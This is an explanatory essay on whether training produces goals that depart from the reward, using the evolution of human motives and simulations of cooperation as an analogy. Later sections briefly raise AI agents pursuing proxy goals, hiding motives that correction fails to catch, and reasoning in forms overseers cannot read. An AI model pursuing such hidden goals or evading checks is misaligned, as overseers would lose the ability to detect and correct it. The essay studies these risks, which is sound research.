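Whichever reward the model received in training, the prompt also asked it to get the highest possible score in points. Cooperating with a random opponent violates that instruction, since defecting earns 1 more point in every round. The model may have learned a goal of maximising the total that overrides the instruction, or it may have learned to disregard the instruction, which was in the prompt throughout training even though the reward did not depend on following it. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the trained model a newly worded instruction to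 maximise its own score, in a game where the highest total requires defection.

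## What does natural selection show about the goals that training produces?

Natural selection is the oldest process known to have produced agents with goals. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for reproductive fitness, or how many copies of their genes they and their relatives leave in later generations. Yet people mostly want other things, such as food, status, friends and fair treatment, and few care how common their genes become.

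Hubinger and colleagues use natural selection as an analogy for training. Evolution corresponds to the training algorithm, fitness to the reward, and the human brain to the trained network. Plants only carry out responses that selection has already favoured, but people make plans, so they can do things that never came up in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. Because people plan for their own goals, they can score very badly on fitness, as when someone decides not to have children.

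### Fitness, inborn rewards and adult values

This comparison leaves out a step, because genes don't specify everything an adult wants. They build a brain that finds some experiences pleasant and others painful from birth, and the person then learns from those experiences for decades. A person's wants can therefore depart from fitness because the inborn rewards don't match fitness, or because the adult's values don't match those rewards.

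Inborn rewards can't track fitness exactly, because no animal can sense how many descendants it will have. *Learning and evolution* explains that the senses supply a huge amount of information during a lifetime, but this information shows only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, add that pleasure and pain are not features of the environment, so a species has to evolve the tendency to feel them in the right conditions. An animal that tried to learn this tendency would need another evaluation to learn from, so at least one evaluation has to be inborn.

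Adult values are also far more detailed than inborn rewards. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *The heritability of human values*, one participant imagines liking a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things. There is no separate gene for each. Genes affect taste and the sense of beauty, while experience can attach those feelings to particular things. For example, someone might like the river a little more because they had their first kiss there.

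| Evolution | Training | The paint shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproductive fitness** | Designed objective | A profitable business in ten years |
| **Inborn rewards** | Specified reward | The day's profit plus a bonus per customer |
| **Learning during a lifetime** | Training | Updates after each day's sales |
| **Adult values** | Learned goal | Perhaps being cheaper than the rival |

In this comparison, adult values can differ from inborn rewards much as a trained network's goal can differ from the reward specified for it. The difference between fitness and inborn rewards is more like a designer's error in writing the reward, except that evolution had no designer who wanted fitness.

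The human taste for sugar, a popular illustration of the analogy, is mostly an example of an error in the reward. People who ruin their health with sweets are pursuing something their brains do reward, just as the agent that sells paint at cost is pursuing its bonus. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether a network will pursue the reward it was trained on.

### Evolved evaluation functions

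Computer simulations can show both steps. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves and changed during the agent's life. The evaluation network rated the agent's situation and stayed the same throughout the agent's life. The agent became more likely to repeat moves that raised the rating and less likely to repeat moves that lowered it.

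The original paper did not report many of its simulation's settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and published the code. Their agents live on a 100-by-100 grid, where plants supply energy, carnivores cause injury and trees offer shelter. An agent dies when its energy or health runs out, and it can reproduce only when it has enough energy. It learns only from its own evaluation network, so reproducing brings it no reward.

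In this version, a plant three squares away produces an input of 0.67, and a plant two squares away produces 0.83. If an agent's evaluation network gives plants a positive weight, a step towards one raises the rating, and the agent learns to approach plants. An agent whose network gives carnivores a positive weight learns to approach carnivores just as readily, and probably dies before it has many offspring. Selection therefore acts on inherited goals through the behaviour that agents learn from them.

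Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better at producing surviving populations than either was alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials per condition and measured how many steps passed before all the agents in a trial died, up to a limit of 2,000.

| Neural agents with | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| **Learning and evolution** | 1,075 |
| **Learning only** | 1,015 |
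| **Fixed random networks** | 905 |
| **Random movement** | 864 |
| **Evolution only** | 837 |

Agents that combined evolution and learning again survived longest, but only about 60 steps longer than those with learning alone. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps was too little time for selection to have much effect. Survival times also don't show what the evolved evaluation networks rated highly.

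Batali and Grundy looked at this more directly. They pointed out that Ackley and Littman had made evaluation fairly easy, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, which determine who dies and who reproduces. In Batali and Grundy's own simulations, agents had to discover which features of the world mattered. In one world, the state consists of four binary digits, and each action flips one of them. A state with two ones adds 1 to fitness, a state with three or four ones subtracts 1, and other states add nothing.

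In some cases, populations evolved evaluations that were accurate enough to guide learning but systematically distorted. These distortions often made the agents' behaviour better adapted, for example by building in a useful strategy. For a similar reason, the short-sighted learner in the previous section earned more against tit-for-tat when its reward included part of its partner's payoff. Selection can therefore favour a mismatch between fitness and inborn rewards.

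In some worlds, learning also helped populations evolve better inborn behaviour, which is known as the Baldwin effect. The effect could make faulty goals harder to detect, because an agent that acts well from birth loses little if its evaluation is wrong. The fault would matter again when the environment changed and the agent had to learn something new.

### Cooperating with a partner one expects never to meet again

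Selection can produce a similar mismatch in the prisoner's dilemma. People often cooperate in anonymous, single-round games, although defecting would earn them more. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated how this might have evolved.

Each generation had 500 agents, paired at random. In the runs described here, half the pairs played one round and half played repeatedly. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. This is the usual game in this report with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Before playing, each agent saw a cue that tended to be higher in pairs that would play repeatedly. The agent then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, for 10,000 generations.

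In one set of simulations, the agents correctly inferred from the cue and the overall frequencies which kind of meeting was more likely. Evolution could change only how often they cooperated given that belief. At the start, they almost never cooperated when they believed the meeting was a one-off.

| Chance that a belief in a single meeting is wrong | Average length of repeated meetings | Evolved rate of cooperation given that belief |
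|---|---|---|
| **16%** | 5 rounds | 87% |
| **16%** | 10 rounds | 96% |
| **7%** | 10 rounds | 47% |

These agents cooperated because defecting in a repeated meeting loses much more than cooperating in a single one. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating for five rounds earns 5 × 2 = 10, while defecting earns 3 once and then nothing. Compared with defecting, cooperating therefore gains 7 if the meeting is repeated and loses 1 if it isn't. At a 16% chance of repetition, the average gain is 0.16 × 7 − 0.84 × 1 = 0.28. With a 7% chance and ten rounds, it is 0.07 × 17 − 0.93 × 1 = 0.26. Partners who defect reduce the average gain, but it remains positive even in the first generation.

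In another set of simulations, the agents always defected when they believed a meeting was one-time and otherwise cooperated. Evolution could change how much evidence they needed to believe this, and they came to need a great deal. In a typical case, they cooperated in about 60% of one-time meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

The same selection pressure thus produced cooperation through different combinations of beliefs and decision rules. Some agents had accurate beliefs and cooperated anyway, while others followed a selfish rule but were slow to believe that they would never meet their partner again. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from mistakes arises here even though the whole history of selection is known.

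Stronger evidence of a single meeting would separate the two kinds of agent. The 60% and 1% figures imply that the agents with the selfish rule defected once the chance of meeting again fell below about 7 or 8%, so they would defect if they were certain of meeting only once. The agents with accurate beliefs cooperated at the same rate whenever they thought a single meeting was more likely, so they would cooperate just as often when nearly certain of it. But the researchers built in that limitation, so evolution could not produce an agent that cooperated at a 16% chance of repetition and defected at 1%.

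### Rival explanations of human generosity

People tip waiters in foreign towns they will never visit again. In the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger, the person dividing the money often gives some away. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* calls these cases a long-standing puzzle, since the people involved are not relatives, won't meet again and have no reputation at stake.

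Several explanations compete with that of Delton and colleagues, and they differ on where generosity departs from fitness. Delton and colleagues explain generosity as an inborn tendency that raises fitness on average and lowers it only in meetings that turn out not to be repeated. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* lists theories of strong reciprocity, a willingness to make sacrifices to cooperate without any present or future reward. Some of them appeal to group selection, in which groups with more cooperators survive disasters that destroy other groups. Generosity would then be part of what selection favoured. Others appeal to culture, in which case people would learn to be generous during their lives.

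In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, Zefferman recreated the 2011 model with help from Delton and Krasnow. He rejected their explanation and interpreted the results as showing the benefits of a norm psychology, a disposition to pick up the rules of one's own society. In *An independent replication* (2014), Delton and Krasnow replied that his work confirms their explanation.

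The 2011 result also depends on what agents can do after defecting. In the simulations, an agent that defects must keep defecting until the meeting ends. A more flexible agent could defect in the first round and start cooperating if there was a second, since a second round shows that the meeting is repeated. Against tit-for-tat, it would earn 3, then −1, then 2 in every later round, for a total of 8 over five rounds. Cooperating throughout would earn 10.

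An agent that opened by defecting would then lose only 2 in a repeated meeting and still gain 1 in a single one, so it would come out ahead on average whenever the chance of repetition was below 1/3. The chances in the table are well below that. Delton and colleagues found the same pattern when their agents played grim trigger and sometimes defected by accident, but an agent that opens by defecting can't restore cooperation with a grim-trigger partner. First-round generosity therefore evolves more easily among unforgiving partners.

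Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013) argue in *Meeting now suggests we will meet again* that meeting someone once is evidence that you will meet them again, so chance meetings may be more likely to be repeated than they appear. If this evidence had often raised the chance of another meeting above 1/3 for our ancestors, cooperating first would have benefited them even with forgiving partners.

### Can training repeat what evolution did?

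Hubinger and colleagues call their analogy with evolution evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. The analogy shows that a process selecting for one thing can produce an agent that plans for something else. A single case can't show how often this happens, and critics have argued that training differs from evolution in ways that make such a mismatch less likely.

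Evolution and gradient descent differ mainly in what they can change. Evolution acts on genetic information, which produces a new brain that then learns for itself (Midler and Vazquez, 2026). It can't pass what a parent learned to a child through the genes, and its feedback is little more than the number of surviving descendants. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce the behaviour, and may do so after every few actions. On this view, people's goals departed so far from reproductive fitness because each brain did an enormous amount of learning that evolution could not supervise. For a trained system's goals to depart from its objective in the same way, a developer would have to build a similar process.

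This is a good reason to compare training with learning during a lifetime, but it doesn't remove the problem. Direct updates fit an agent's behaviour to the reward only in the situations where it trains, so the CoinRun agents could still run past the moved coin. The brain's inborn rewards also give frequent feedback, yet people still come to care about particular rivers and neighbours. The analogy is weaker as evidence that a trained agent's goal will be unrelated to its reward, since most of what people value is connected to something they once found rewarding.

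Another reply is that designers can correct an agent's goals before releasing it, whereas evolution has no foresight and could not adjust people's desires before they invented contraception. A designer can test the agent in an unfamiliar situation and, if it pursues the wrong thing, change the training, for example by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels.

But a designer has to find a situation in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour. The regret-based methods described earlier could make such levels more common when they were rare, but generally failed if training contained none and the adversary could not create one. Correction also works only on faults that the designer notices, and training against those faults may favour agents whose motives are harder to detect.

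Critics also point out that humans have done very well as measured by evolutionary fitness. There are more than eight billion people, even though few try to maximise their fitness. This counts against the idea that any mismatch between an agent's goals and the objective it was selected for soon leads to disaster.

Reward-maximising behaviour is weaker evidence that an agent's goal matches the designed objective. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for their children had descendants without having to want descendants. With contraception, people can have the same desires and leave few or no descendants. If couples came to have 1.4 surviving children on average, each generation would be 30% smaller than the last. Selection would presumably favour people with a stronger wish for children, but this would take many generations to reverse the decline.

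### Models that reason at length or keep learning

Some newer arguments restore part of the resemblance between training and natural selection. Language models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their weights stay fixed while they reason, but they can compare plans and adopt intermediate aims. Training then acts on the results of this search for solutions, much as evolution acts on the results of a lifetime.

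The analogy between evolution and training is still loose, because a training update can strengthen or weaken the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, whereas an animal's thoughts don't enter its genes. Each chain of reasoning also starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about human values from text, while a newborn has to learn them. If models came to reason in an internal form that people can't read, designers could no longer check the steps, although training could still adjust them.

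A model that kept changing its weights after release would be a closer match, especially if it learned from a signal it computed itself. Its original training would then supply the starting behaviour and the evaluation that guides later learning, as evolution does in Ackley and Littman's simulation. The gap between fitness and inborn rewards would become relevant to the model's goals, along with the gap between inborn rewards and adult values.

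In the paint shops, the supplier might select agents by annual profit, while each agent continued to learn from an inherited preference for a busy shop. Selection would keep that preference as long as busy shops were profitable. But an agent might later discover that selling paint for almost nothing fills the shop best. If the supplier looked only at annual profits, it would find out too late to save the business. Unlike evolution, the supplier could check the agent every evening and restore an earlier version.

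### What an agent's origin can settle

An agent's history limits the goals it could have. Selection can favour a goal only if agents can detect or represent its object, and only if pursuing it made a difference in situations that occurred. Our ancestors could taste sugar, and those who sought it got more energy. They knew nothing about genes, so selection could not have favoured a wish to spread them. Similarly, CoinRun training could reinforce going for the coin or running to the right, since both brought the reward, but it could not have reinforced standing still.

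History doesn't determine which of the remaining candidates an agent adopted. In the 2011 simulations, for example, agents came to cooperate through either their motives or their beliefs, depending on what the researchers allowed to evolve. An agent that keeps learning may also have changed since selection last acted on it.

Varying a generous agent's chance of meeting the same partner again could show what the agent pursues now. This test is hard to run on people because, as Delton and colleagues note, an experimenter's assurance that a game will be played only once may conflict with signs that the other players belong to the participant's own community. With a simulated agent, the experimenter controls the cue that indicates how likely another meeting is, and can set it as low as necessary.
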